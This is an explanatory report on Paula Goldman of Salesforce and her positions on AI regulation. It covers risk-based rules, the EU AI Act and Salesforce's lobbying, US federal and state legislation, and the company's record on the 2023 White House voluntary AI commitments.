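# Paula Goldman on AI regulation and voluntary industry commitments

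## Who is Paula Goldman, and what does she mean by risk-based regulation?

Paula Goldman is the first chief ethical and humane use officer of Salesforce, an American company that sells software to other businesses, mostly for dealing with their customers. In 2023 she publicly called for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). She and Salesforce favour risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm.

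She came to Salesforce from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar. She led its work on impact investing, which seeks social benefit as well as profit, and then ran its Tech and Society Solutions Lab. Salesforce (2018) announced her appointment on 10 December 2018, and she started on 7 January 2019 as a vice president under the chief equality officer. She is now also an executive vice president of product. In CXOTalk's *Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, an interview from September 2026, she described a team that works with engineers and sometimes tries to break a product before it ships. Her staff test it with odd questions and different accents, or ask it for things it should refuse. According to *Building a responsible AI future*, an article written from Salesforce's point of view on the OECD's AI policy site, her office's staff review new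 AI products for risk, and its head meets a board committee every quarter.

Goldman has also advised the US government. According to her OECD biography, *Paula Goldman*, she was a member of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress set up to advise the president, and chaired its working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content). NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) lists her alongside a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, a trade union technologist and several academics. The committee's advice was not binding, and a government spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) said it was up to the president and a White House office to decide what to do with it.

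The nearest candidate for a publication on regulation by Goldman's working group is NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023), a short October paper on generative AI "away from the frontier", meaning systems less advanced than the newest. The whole committee issued it without naming a working group, so the link to Goldman is a guess based on the subject. The members worried that the voluntary commitments several technology companies had made to the White House covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, while the public was already using weaker ones. They wanted companies to extend those commitments to weaker systems according to risk, with independent testing and shared information. For open-source systems, which anyone can alter, they wanted the federal standards institute NIST to develop test environments with universities, civil society and industry. They asked for no new law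 and thought officials needed to understand the risks before deciding where regulation might be necessary.

Few of the relevant statements on regulation are Goldman's alone. Her interviews and signed answers give her own view. She and Eric Loeb, who heads government affairs at Salesforce, both signed the main policy text, so she endorsed all of it, but it is unclear which parts she wrote. The rest is company position, usually voiced by other people. Loeb often does this, and Mukherjee reports that he asked for flexible policies and warned that one uniform approach cannot suit every region. *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Benioff, the chief executive, said AI companies should regulate themselves or get sued. His view differs from the text Goldman signed, in which she and Loeb look to governments for rules.

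### The seven points of November 2023

President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. On 1 November Salesforce (2023) published the response by Goldman and Loeb. They welcomed the order, wrote that policymakers must help lead in creating risk-based frameworks, and made seven points:

1. Companies should protect people's privacy, and the country needs a comprehensive privacy law.
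2. Companies should tell people when they are dealing with an AI, above all in high-risk decisions, and let them find out how the system reached its answer.
3. Smaller models often do the job well and can be better for the planet, so governments should encourage firms to disclose their carbon footprint.
4. Policy should address whole AI systems, not just models.
5. Governments should help create datasets that suit their own countries and cultures while preserving privacy.
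6. Work on today's risks prepares people for tomorrow's.
7. "Appropriate guardrails unlock innovation."

The seven points are priorities, some for companies and some for governments, rather than draft legislation. Goldman and Loeb proposed no regulator or penalties, and they used "high risk" in two of the points without defining it.

The fourth point, the distinction between models and systems, is the most substantive. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is what people encounter, which includes the model, the data fed into it and the application around it. Goldman and Loeb called this the "whole layer cake". The same model can write limericks or rank job applicants, so a lawmaker who looks only at the model, for instance at its size, cannot tell those uses apart. This point is also the easiest to attribute to Goldman personally, because she made it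 alone in *From Code to Conscience*, an interview for a Salesforce trade site. She urged a focus there "not just on AI models but on the broader systems".

Regulating applications has a limit, because some dangers come from the model itself and are present in every application built on it. The advisory committee had listed one a few weeks earlier, that a system might give somebody techniques for making chemical weapons. Rules about applications would do little to prevent that if anyone could download the model and use it without the application. Goldman and Loeb left room for addressing such dangers. They wrote "not just models", and they were glad that NIST would set standards for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

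They were responding to people who think concern about the dangers of advanced AI competes with concern about present harms such as bias. They argued that solutions accumulate, because a company that learns to test and correct today's systems gains "muscle memory" for the next ones. Goldman made much the same case to the podcaster Kevin Werbach, according to Poddtoppen's *Paula Goldman Putting Humans at the Helm*. The argument seems right for monitoring, because a company that logs what its software does today would want the same logs if the software were far more capable and had begun to misbehave. It seems weaker for dangers that have no small version to practise on. The two authors did favour acting on present risks, closing the point with a warning against letting "fears of the future" hold up action now.

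The seventh point rests on an argument about trust. Goldman and Loeb wrote that business customers ask first about the control of their data and worry that AI may not be safe. The argument is that a public standard would give these customers a reason to believe sellers' promises, so more of them would buy. Goldman had argued something similar in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Paula Goldman*, a page of her signed answers to survey questions, where she strongly disagreed that responsible AI programmes constrain innovation. But she was referring to guardrails that companies put on themselves. The claim that *laws* help innovation goes further, and the only evidence for it in the November text is the company's own report of what its customers want. The claim also depends heavily on what "appropriate" means.

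### Sorting uses by risk

Goldman and Loeb did not explain what a risk-based framework is. They linked the words to a set of principles that Salesforce published in July 2023 without a named author. The principles are a company position, but Goldman referred her readers to them, and they are the best available guide to what she means.

The company proposed that regulation focus on high-risk applications, especially those with legal, financial or ethical implications that could do significant harm or affect a person's rights and freedoms. In its example, a small team of engineers building a chatbot to teach college students to cook should face fewer guardrails and less oversight than healthcare providers using AI to help diagnose patients and plan their care.

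The ranking is uncontroversial, but the two cases differ in three ways at once. One involves low stakes and a small team building a tool, while the other involves high stakes and presumably larger institutions using one. If risk is what counts, only the stakes should matter, and a three-person start-up with a diagnostic tool should be regulated like the hospitals. The cooking bot can also cause serious harm, since bad advice on home canning can put a student in hospital. A regulator therefore has to choose between grading a tool by its purpose and grading it by the worst thing it might plausibly do, and the principles do not specify which.

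Salesforce wanted rules to differ by context, control and use. It wanted developers, who build or train a system, to be accountable for how they trained it and on what data. It wanted deployers, who put the system to use with real people and decide what it is for, to set the rules for those interactions.

For high-risk systems the company accepted impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whom a system might hurt and how, as "one way" to promote accountability. It was more cautious about licences, writing that licences or notifications to government "can serve a useful role" provided that regulators apply them according to risk and weigh them against competition, innovation and the ability of new firms to enter the market. It also asked regulators to check whether existing law already covered a problem before writing new law. Only the November text carries Goldman's signature,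 and it is vaguer. Goldman and Loeb mentioned neither assessments nor licences, and instead of distinguishing developers from deployers they wrote that everyone in the AI value chain must play a role.

### A bank, an agent and another firm's model

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent, a program that works through a series of steps towards a goal, from Salesforce and uses it on loan applications. The agent runs on a language model that another firm trained. It gathers each applicant's papers, compares them with the bank's records and recommends whether to approve the loan. If a woman with sound finances is refused, who is responsible?

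Goldman gave loan approvals to MIT Sloan Management Review as an example of a significant decision in which AI can hurt people, so they are a fair test of the July principles. Those principles make responsibility easy to assign in some cases. The model's maker should be responsible if the model learned from its training data to mark down people from certain districts, and the bank should be responsible if it told the agent to apply an income threshold that the bank had dropped two years earlier.

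Salesforce's role is harder to classify. It neither trained the model nor refused the loan, but it chose which model to offer, built the agent around it and supplied the safeguards. The July principles do not address a firm in that position. In another of her survey answers, about AI tools from third parties, Goldman wrote that companies are responsible for "the tools we bring to market", and she included tools from partners. By that standard, Salesforce cannot simply refer the woman to the model's maker. Her statement concerns corporate duty rather than legal liability, but it goes further than the company's principles do.

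*Building a responsible AI future* explains that Salesforce's contractual acceptable use policy also forbids customers from using its AI for automated decisions with legal consequences. A loan refusal very probably counts as one, so the bank would need an employee to make the decision. That protects the applicant if the employee really decides. It also moves responsibility towards the bank, because Salesforce can then say its product only gave advice.

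Now suppose the employee has ninety seconds for each file and the agent is nearly always right. The employee may come to trust it too much, a problem Goldman recognizes. She told CXOTalk that lawyers keep filing briefs with material invented by AI, well over 1,000 cases by one count, and she blamed overtrust. She wants a person to stay accountable, but she also said that no one can practically check 50,000 data points and that doing so would defeat the point of an agent. She recommends a "human at the helm", who sets the agent's limits in advance and is alerted to anomalies. This is sensible, but a person who sees only what the software flags depends on whoever built the flagging. The bank would be accountable, but it would rely on its supplier, Salesforce, for much of what it needs to exercise that accountability.

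In the hardest version of this case, no one is to blame. The model is slightly skewed, the agent shows its recommendation without reasons, and the employee is in a hurry. Each party has roughly followed the principles, and the woman still doesn't get the loan. A legislature could make the bank fully liable to her and let it recover the money from its suppliers. Neither the July principles nor the November text addresses who should be liable.

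### Whom the division suits

There is still a good case for dividing duties this way, because it puts each duty on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A bank cannot inspect a model's training data, and the model's maker does not know what income threshold a particular bank has set. A maker that had to answer for every use would forbid many useful ones, and only the largest banks could afford to take part if they had to answer for the training. "Control" is the important word in the July principles, and it is a reasonable basis for a law.

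It is also convenient for Salesforce, whose business often lies between the two parties that the principles name. In August 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, a partnership in which Anthropic's model Claude supplies the reasoning and Salesforce supplies the business data, workflows and governance. The first product lets sales staff use Salesforce's software from within Claude. A law that made Anthropic responsible for training and the customer responsible for use could leave Salesforce with few duties.

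In a May 2024 white paper on AI policy, Salesforce (2024) drew a second distinction, between enterprise AI, which firms sell to organisations for their work, and consumer AI, which anyone can use. The company argued that enterprise tools have narrower inputs and outputs because they serve specific business needs, and that they run on curated data that customers have agreed to provide. It added that sellers of these tools have a commercial reason to offer extra security, and that their contracts and procurement rules often require regular reviews, whereas consumers have no chance to negotiate. Sabastian Niles, the chief legal officer, spoke for the paper, so this is the company's position and not a statement by Goldman.

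Some of that is true and matters. A narrow tool is easier to test than an open-ended one, and a bank's lawyers can negotiate protections that a person clicking "I agree" can't. But the distinction classifies AI by who buys it, when risk-based regulation is supposed to classify it by who gets hurt. Lending, hiring and diagnosis are all enterprise uses, while the cooking chatbot is a consumer product. The contract in the made-up case protects the bank, but the woman who wanted the loan never signed it. By the company's own definition of high risk, enterprise AI should get lighter rules only where selling to businesses lowers the danger to people like her.

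Salesforce has used the distinction between enterprise and consumer AI in lobbying. Invezz's *Salesforce UK chief calls for tailored AI regulations* reported in October 2024 that Zahra Bahrololoumi, who ran Salesforce in the UK and Ireland, had asked the British government to treat the two differently. A government spokesperson said that its rules would target the most powerful models, an approach that might well spare a company like Salesforce. The fourth point of November 2023 counts in Goldman's favour here, because a law that covered data, models and apps would apply to Salesforce's own products. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have asked for a law that covered only models.

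Goldman's newest work, *Manage the Machine* (Goldman, 2026), published on 15 September 2026, advises managers on how to divide work between people and AI. Its nine chapters range from sales to hiring to product design, and none is about regulation; the closest is about AI in legal and corporate affairs. In the CXOTalk interview that month, the host asked whether the idea of AI taking over ever scared her. She said that no one knows how fast the technology will progress, that companies need to build in controls and make AI "monitorable", and that anyone who buys or uses AI should demand this of them. In that answer she made sellers and buyers responsible for controlling AI, whereas in 2023 she had given governments a large share of that responsibility. But she was answering a question about fear, and the book is for managers, so this is weak evidence that she has changed her mind about law.

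## What does she want from lawmakers in Europe and the United States?

Goldman wants governments to set common rules for AI. In the United States, she wants Congress to write them, and she thinks a privacy law should come first. She has said little about the details of any particular law. Salesforce has said far more, and some of its lobbying in Europe fits poorly with her statements.

### Praise for the EU AI Act

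The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known example of risk-based regulation. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies that sell AI for those uses must test it, document it and make human oversight possible. The Act sets lighter disclosure duties for chatbots and generated images, and none for most other uses. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

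Goldman's own praise for the EU's AI Act amounts to about a sentence. In an undated interview on Salesforce's website, she said she was encouraged by talk of a national privacy bill in America and by "the AI regulation that's being developed in Europe". The interview is probably from early 2023, since its introduction presents chatbots that write college essays as a novelty and the Act was still a draft. She warned that many important details remained open, but she liked the prospect of guardrails "that everyone can follow", because they would make it easier to act responsibly. Presumably she meant that a firm that pays for careful testing loses less business when its rivals have to pay for it too.

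In November 2023 she and Loeb cited the draft Act, alongside Biden's executive order, as a sign that governments recognised their role. That commits her to the general idea of the law but not to any specific article.

Salesforce (2024) went further on 13 March 2024, when the European Parliament approved the Act, calling the vote a "historic milestone". It praised the Act for sorting uses by risk, requiring transparency, dividing responsibility along the AI value chain and adding rules on data. It also liked the "sandboxes" in which small firms can experiment under supervision, and a central AI Office to oversee enforcement.

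Loeb had asked a month earlier for "globally interoperable" rules. National laws can be interoperable without being identical, if a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the next. In Tech Brew's *Salesforce's principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide* (2024), his colleague Kathy Baxter, an AI ethicist at Salesforce, called for countries to identify the 80 per cent of requirements they roughly share, and then list what is peculiar to each. The goal is deliberately modest, since Tech Monitor reported that Loeb thought a single global rulebook a "tall order". Goldman endorsed a looser version in the November text, where she and Loeb welcomed the order's call to work with other nations.

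### What Salesforce asked for in Brussels

In two of the papers it filed in the German parliament's public lobbying register, Salesforce asks for changes to European law. Both papers are company positions and do not carry Goldman's name.

The earlier one is Salesforce's *Call for Evidence* (2025), a submission to the European Commission dated 14 October 2025. The company complained that the Act's high-risk list was too broad, and its main example was hiring. It argued that employers had used AI for years to match and filter résumés, and that such tools should not count as high-risk as long as a human makes the final decision to hire or dismiss. It proposed new wording that could exempt a listed use if there was "meaningful human intervention or review", and it wanted the Commission to simplify the rest of the list.

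The argument about hiring is weak. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the software passes 50 of them to a recruiter. The recruiter makes every final decision but never sees the other 950, so the software has effectively rejected most of the applicants. The Act's list explicitly includes filtering job applications, and hiring also seems to meet the company's own 2023 test for high risk. The proposal might still work if regulators interpreted "meaningful" to require the recruiter to look at the rejected applications too, but then the tool would save the recruiter much less time.

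Goldman had already expressed doubts about this kind of safeguard. At a Fortune conference in London in April 2024, she described "human in the loop" as having a person check before a machine makes a consequential decision, and said, "I think that's no longer good enough". She wanted products that let people see what is happening across the whole system. She was talking about design, not the Act, and she may well think that a hiring tool with better controls deserves lighter rules. But eighteen months later, the company cited roughly the check she had called inadequate as a reason for regulators to lift the high-risk label.

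Other requests in the submission are easier to defend. The Act requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but European data protection law lets a supplier that handles customers' data use it only as those customers instruct, so Salesforce wanted to give customers tools to do the monitoring themselves. It also asked each member state to accept approvals from the others, and asked the Commission to recognise ISO 42001, an existing international standard, because the EU's own technical standards were late. These changes would save companies money without obviously exposing anyone to more harm, although mutual recognition might lead firms to seek approval from the most lenient authority.

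The Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. While the EU institutions negotiated the final text, the company set out four requests in Salesforce's *Recommendations for Trilogues Negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI*:

- **High-risk duties.** The Commission wanted these to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. Salesforce backed the Council and Parliament, which wanted to fix the start at 2 December 2027.
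- **Registration.** A supplier can decide that its product is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed area such as hiring, but must then register it in an EU database. Salesforce supported the Commission's plan to drop registration and let suppliers keep their reasoning on file for authorities who ask.
- **Labelling.** Suppliers must mark AI-generated content. Parliament would have given existing products until 2 November 2026, and the Commission and Council until 2 February 2027. Salesforce wanted twelve months' grace, for new products as well as existing ones.
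- **Information for other firms.** Parliament wanted the original supplier to help any firm that turns its system into a high-risk one, with technical documents, known failures and access for testing. Salesforce asked negotiators to reject this.

The company had a reason for each. A fixed date is easier to plan for, and the official code explaining the labelling duty was not due until the summer of 2026. But a fixed date also ruled out the earlier start that the Commission's version allowed. Dropping registration would have made it harder for outsiders to find out which products companies had excused from the high-risk rules on their own judgement.

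The request about information is the hardest to reconcile with Salesforce's praise for the Act in 2024. The company had applauded the Act for dividing responsibility along the value chain, and Goldman and Loeb had written that everyone in that chain must play a role. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's system can hardly play its role without knowing how that system fails. Salesforce replied that it supported sharing information, that the Act already struck a balance, and that the Commission was preparing guidance. Parliament's text also had a large exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. So the company was objecting to a stronger duty, not asking to remove the existing one.

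Most of these requests are compatible with the earlier endorsement. A company can support a law and still find parts of it clumsy, and the complaint that the high-risk list is too long follows from the principle that rules should track risk. But hiring was on the list when Salesforce applauded the Act, and nearly everything the company has asked for since would give suppliers fewer duties or more time. Salesforce got the later dates it wanted when the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

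### Her forecast about Congress

In early 2024, Goldman gave CNBC an interview at a trade show in Barcelona. According to VCPost's *Salesforce's Chief Ethical Officer Optimistic About US AI Regulation*, she saw momentum towards AI laws in the United States, citing agreement between the parties in the Senate that the country needed them. She preferred federal legislation to state laws because it would keep standards uniform.

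Her colleague Hugh Gamble, who handles federal affairs for Salesforce, told Computer Weekly that April that Biden's order was a great first step, but not legislation. The company hoped for progress in Congress before the summer, though the reporter gathered from talk at its Washington event that this might be "a forlorn hope".

By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. In *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, the law firm FKKS counts dozens of federal bills on subjects from deepfakes to chatbots, of which very few became law. One that did is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

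Goldman was right that the two parties could agree. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that same September for a vote on their joint AI bill. But agreeing that a law is needed does not get a particular bill to a vote. Nearly three years later, her optimism looks misplaced, though she set no deadline, at least in the summary of the interview, and could still turn out to be right.

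Some states have already passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

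Goldman objected to this patchwork of state laws, and the two reporting deadlines illustrate her point. A developer with customers in both states has to build its procedures around the shorter deadline and still satisfy two sets of officials. That is costly, but these firms can afford it, and without the state laws there would have been no comparable federal rules. Baxter was more positive about state legislation. When Tech Brew asked her about SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, she wanted more precise wording but said she loved that the state was "always at the forefront".

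*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three leading AI bills in Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

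If one of these bills passes, Goldman will have a federal law, but not one that closely matches what she asked for. She and Loeb wanted policy to address whole systems and not just models, with attention to high-risk uses. The bills, like the three state laws, concentrate on the most powerful models, so they would do little about a lender that used an ordinary model badly.

### Overriding the states

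Federal law can also pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. Republicans in Congress tried this in 2025 with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026) notes that the budget law of 4 July left it out. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, possibly through the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the idea.

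The White House took up the idea on 20 March 2026 in a legislative framework that urged Congress to adopt a federal rulebook. The framework changed no law, and Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to prepare for continued overlap between state and federal rules. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But by December, none of the three leading bills, including Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

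Neither Goldman nor Salesforce appears to have taken a public side on pre-empting state AI laws. Goldman argued for uniform standards and called clear guardrails essential, so she can hardly have wanted a bare ban on state regulation, which would leave much of the field without rules. A federal law that replaced the state laws would give her the uniform standards she described. The December 2026 bills would instead set a national minimum and let states add to it. People everywhere would gain some protection, but companies would still face different rules in different states, and it is unknown whether she would accept that compromise.

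In an interview published by Salesforce (2023), Gamble complained that without a federal privacy law, companies have to comply with different laws in different places. Salesforce later applauded a privacy bill that would have overridden most of the states' comprehensive privacy laws. This suggests the company would welcome federal pre-emption of state AI laws if a substantial federal law came with it, but that is only an inference, and it is about the company rather than Goldman.

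### Why privacy should come first

In November 2023 Goldman and Loeb gave a second reason for wanting a federal privacy law, besides protecting people: it would "help pave the way for other AI legislation". They did not explain how one law prepares for the other. The argument seems to run like this:

1. AI runs on data, and much of that data is personal. Developers train models on it, and businesses then give the models their customers' records to work with.
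2. People usually hand over data for a particular purpose. A shopper who types in an address to receive a parcel has not agreed to let anyone train a model on it.
3. A legislature therefore needs rules on what companies may collect, what counts as consent and when they may reuse data. Without them, an AI law has no settled answer to whether a company was entitled to its raw material.
4. Once those rules exist, lawmakers can build on them, because companies will already keep records of their data and officials will have experience of enforcing people's rights over it.

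Baxter told Tech Brew that "if you don't have data ethics, you can't have AI ethics". Goldman said at the London conference that people "have not talked enough about data" and that discussions of regulation had largely left out data governance. She predicted this would change within the year.

The fourth step has the best evidence behind it. Gamble pointed out that a 2022 federal privacy bill, which Salesforce supported but which stalled, already contained provisions on assessing algorithms. Many state privacy laws limit "profiling", which often means automated decisions about people. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* describes these limits as a de facto means of enforcing rules on AI. State attorneys general can use them without waiting for a new AI statute. A law of that kind might be more useful to the woman refused a loan in the earlier example than anything now before Congress.

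In April 2024 the chairs of the Senate and House commerce committees, a Democrat and a Republican, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. Salesforce called it "critical progress" and said AI made such a law even more necessary. That June, the House committee cancelled a session to work on the bill, which died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, the groundwork that Goldman and Loeb wanted.

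Europe has had such a law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018, and Salesforce has asked for looser rules there. In its October 2025 submission, the company wrote that Europe's commitment to privacy was "not under question", and proposed that a single consent should cover all the processing involved in developing an AI system. The developer would have to describe the type of system and illustrate its main functions. Salesforce also proposed that if a person asked for their data to be erased, the developer could give them an explanation instead of retraining or deleting a model that had learned from it, provided the developer had taken reasonable steps beforehand to keep personal data out of the model.

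Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult because nobody can simply look it up and delete it, and retraining can be very expensive. But the proposal would weaken people's control exactly where, according to the privacy-first argument, they need it. Goldman and Loeb had written that companies should not use any datasets that fail to respect privacy and consent, a standard that is much easier to meet if consent is defined broadly enough.

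Even a strict privacy law would not prevent many of AI's harms. A chatbot can handle a diabetic's data properly and still tell her to take the wrong dose of insulin. An agent authorized to read a company's accounts can pay the wrong supplier or delete the records. The invented material in lawyers' briefs that worries Goldman need not violate anyone's privacy. Preventing such harms requires rules on testing, on what an agent may do without permission and on who pays for the harm it causes. Congress could write those rules without first passing a privacy law.

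## What did Salesforce promise the White House in September 2023, and what did it do?

Salesforce promised to test its AI for dangers, protect its models from theft, reward people who report faults and tell the public what its systems can and cannot do. A year later it reported many actions and one measured improvement. Outside researchers compared the company's public documents with its promises and gave it 15 points out of 30.

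Salesforce made the promises on 12 September 2023, with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a similar pledge in July, according to NPR's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023).

### Eight commitments and no penalty

The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) agreed to:

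1. Red-team their models or systems, with their own staff and with outside experts, for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and join a forum that develops common standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
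5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that audio or images came from an AI.
6. Publish what their models or systems can do, where they fail, which uses suit them and how they performed in safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use advanced AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand the technology.

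Some parts of the commitments are precise, such as the agreement that only employees who need the model weights for their jobs should have access to them. Other parts are so loose that a company could hardly break them. The research promise, for example, commits companies "generally" to "advancing privacy, protecting children" and several other goals.

The pledge also has a gap for Salesforce, which often builds its products on other firms' models. Where the pledge mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful than the best one the signing company had already produced. The July version was narrower still, which worried Goldman's advisory committee. The headings on testing and public reporting refer to models or systems, but the detailed duties under them mostly apply to releases of new models. If Salesforce builds a bank's loan agent on another firm's model, it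 can argue that those duties fall on the other firm. Seven weeks after the signing, Goldman and Loeb wrote that policy should address whole systems, and by that standard the pledge was badly designed for their own company.

No law obliges the companies to keep these promises, as Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* noted, and the White House set up no way to check on them. A company that broke one might still face action under other rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note on the July version, pointed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices and has sometimes treated broken public promises as deception. The FTC would find it much easier to prove that a company had run three safety tests after announcing 19 than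 that it had not advanced privacy enough. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep public statements vague, which makes such pledges harder to check.

The White House called the pledge "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended their promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Biden issued an executive order within two months, but Congress did not pass the bipartisan legislation his administration also wanted.

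### Goldman's part

Goldman does not appear to have taken a public part in the signing. Company representatives met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients. FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* named an attendee from Palantir but nobody from Salesforce, and the White House named no company representatives in its announcement. Goldman may well have worked on the pledge privately, since her office is responsible for testing and reviewing AI products, but that is a guess.

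Goldman did endorse the pledge later. In February 2024 she and Niles, the chief legal officer, announced in a short text that Salesforce had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that NIST had set up to work on AI safety (Salesforce 2024). They cited Salesforce's signing of the pledge as an example of how it worked with governments and others on "responsible, risk-based, and globally applicable AI norms". In their November 2023 text for Salesforce, she and Loeb had not mentioned the pledge, although they welcomed the G7's new code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

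Canadian Business raised the pledge with Goldman in *All of a Sudden the Moment Is Here*, an undated interview that seems to come from early 2024, and asked how other companies were putting such safeguards into practice compared with Salesforce. Goldman replied that companies traded notes in workshops, but enterprise and consumer AI were very different. She said Salesforce had written an acceptable use policy for AI, to her knowledge the first for enterprise products, and she hoped others would follow and that Salesforce could learn from them. She added, "there are no standards yet in the enterprise space—we're trying to create them."

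She did not discuss any of the eight commitments. Her answer makes sense if she thought that a pledge about powerful new models offered little guidance to a company selling business software, but it is too strong if she meant that such companies had no guidance at all. In the February text, she and Niles mentioned that Salesforce staff had worked with NIST on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks. Presumably she meant that nobody had yet written standards specifically for enterprise AI. She also called the company's policy a set of "early answers" that it would revise, a fairly modest description of a standard.

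### The company's own account

Salesforce published *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* on 23 September 2024. It has no named author, so it is a company position. It is a web summary of a longer white paper, which may include details the summary leaves out.

| Promise | What Salesforce reported | Missing from the web summary |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 19 internal and two external exercises; 35 per cent fewer toxic, biased or unsafe outputs in one marketing feature; new guardrails against bias in AI agents | Which dangers the testers looked for; how often the feature went wrong before and after |
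| Information sharing | More than 20 public articles; guides for customers | Any private exchange of information with companies or governments |
| Model weights | Security and legal approval for AI features; secure storage for access keys; separate "trust zones" | Who has access to the weights; how the company would detect an insider stealing them |
| Outside reports | More than $18.9 million for bug bounties, which reward people who find security flaws; a way for users to report problems | Whether the bounties cover faults in AI; how much of the money came after the pledge |
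| Labelling | More than 350 ethics reviews of AI products, leading to over 100 standard guardrails | Any watermark or other label |
| Public reporting | Documents on product risks; model cards for some predictive models | Model cards for generative models |
| Research on risks | Studies of trust and safety in language models; a free software library for safety checks; money for research staff | What the findings changed in the company's products |
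| Social problems | Support for non-profits building climate tools; a plan to reduce AI's environmental impact | What the climate tools achieved; any work on public understanding of AI |

Nearly all the numbers measure activity, and a company can run 19 exercises without fixing anything. The 350 reviews are somewhat better evidence. They led Salesforce to build guardrails into its products, so the reviewers evidently found things to improve. It would help to know how often the reviews delayed or stopped a product.

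The 35 per cent cut is the only measured result, and it is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the marketing feature originally produced something offensive in 20 of every 100 attempts, the cut brought that down to 13, which is still too many for anyone to use it. If the original rate was 20 in every 100,000, the feature was already fairly safe. The figure also covers only one feature. It does suggest that Salesforce followed good practice by measuring harmful outputs, changing the product and measuring again.

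Salesforce's answer on labelling is its strangest. The pledge covers only audio and visual content, so a sales email written by AI needs no label, and most of what Salesforce's own models produce is text. The company could have explained that the promise barely applied to it, but it described its ethics reviews instead. Those reviews may do more good than a watermark, but people can't use them to check whether a picture is real.

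Public reporting has a similar mismatch. Model cards are short public descriptions of a model, including its data, uses and risks, and Salesforce compares them to nutrition labels. The summary mentions them only for predictive models, which forecast things such as whether a customer will buy, while the pledge is about generative AI. But Salesforce had also published a technical report on its own language model, XGen-7B, so the gap in its reporting was smaller than the summary suggests. Goldman's author page at Salesforce also lists a June 2026 post on using model cards to report AI's environmental impact.

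### Half marks from outside researchers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive outside test of the pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's wording, and gave a company a point for each question that its documents answered well enough. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76 per cent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

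The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Salesforce scored 50 per cent, the same as Nvidia. Of the eight companies that signed in September 2023, only IBM scored higher.

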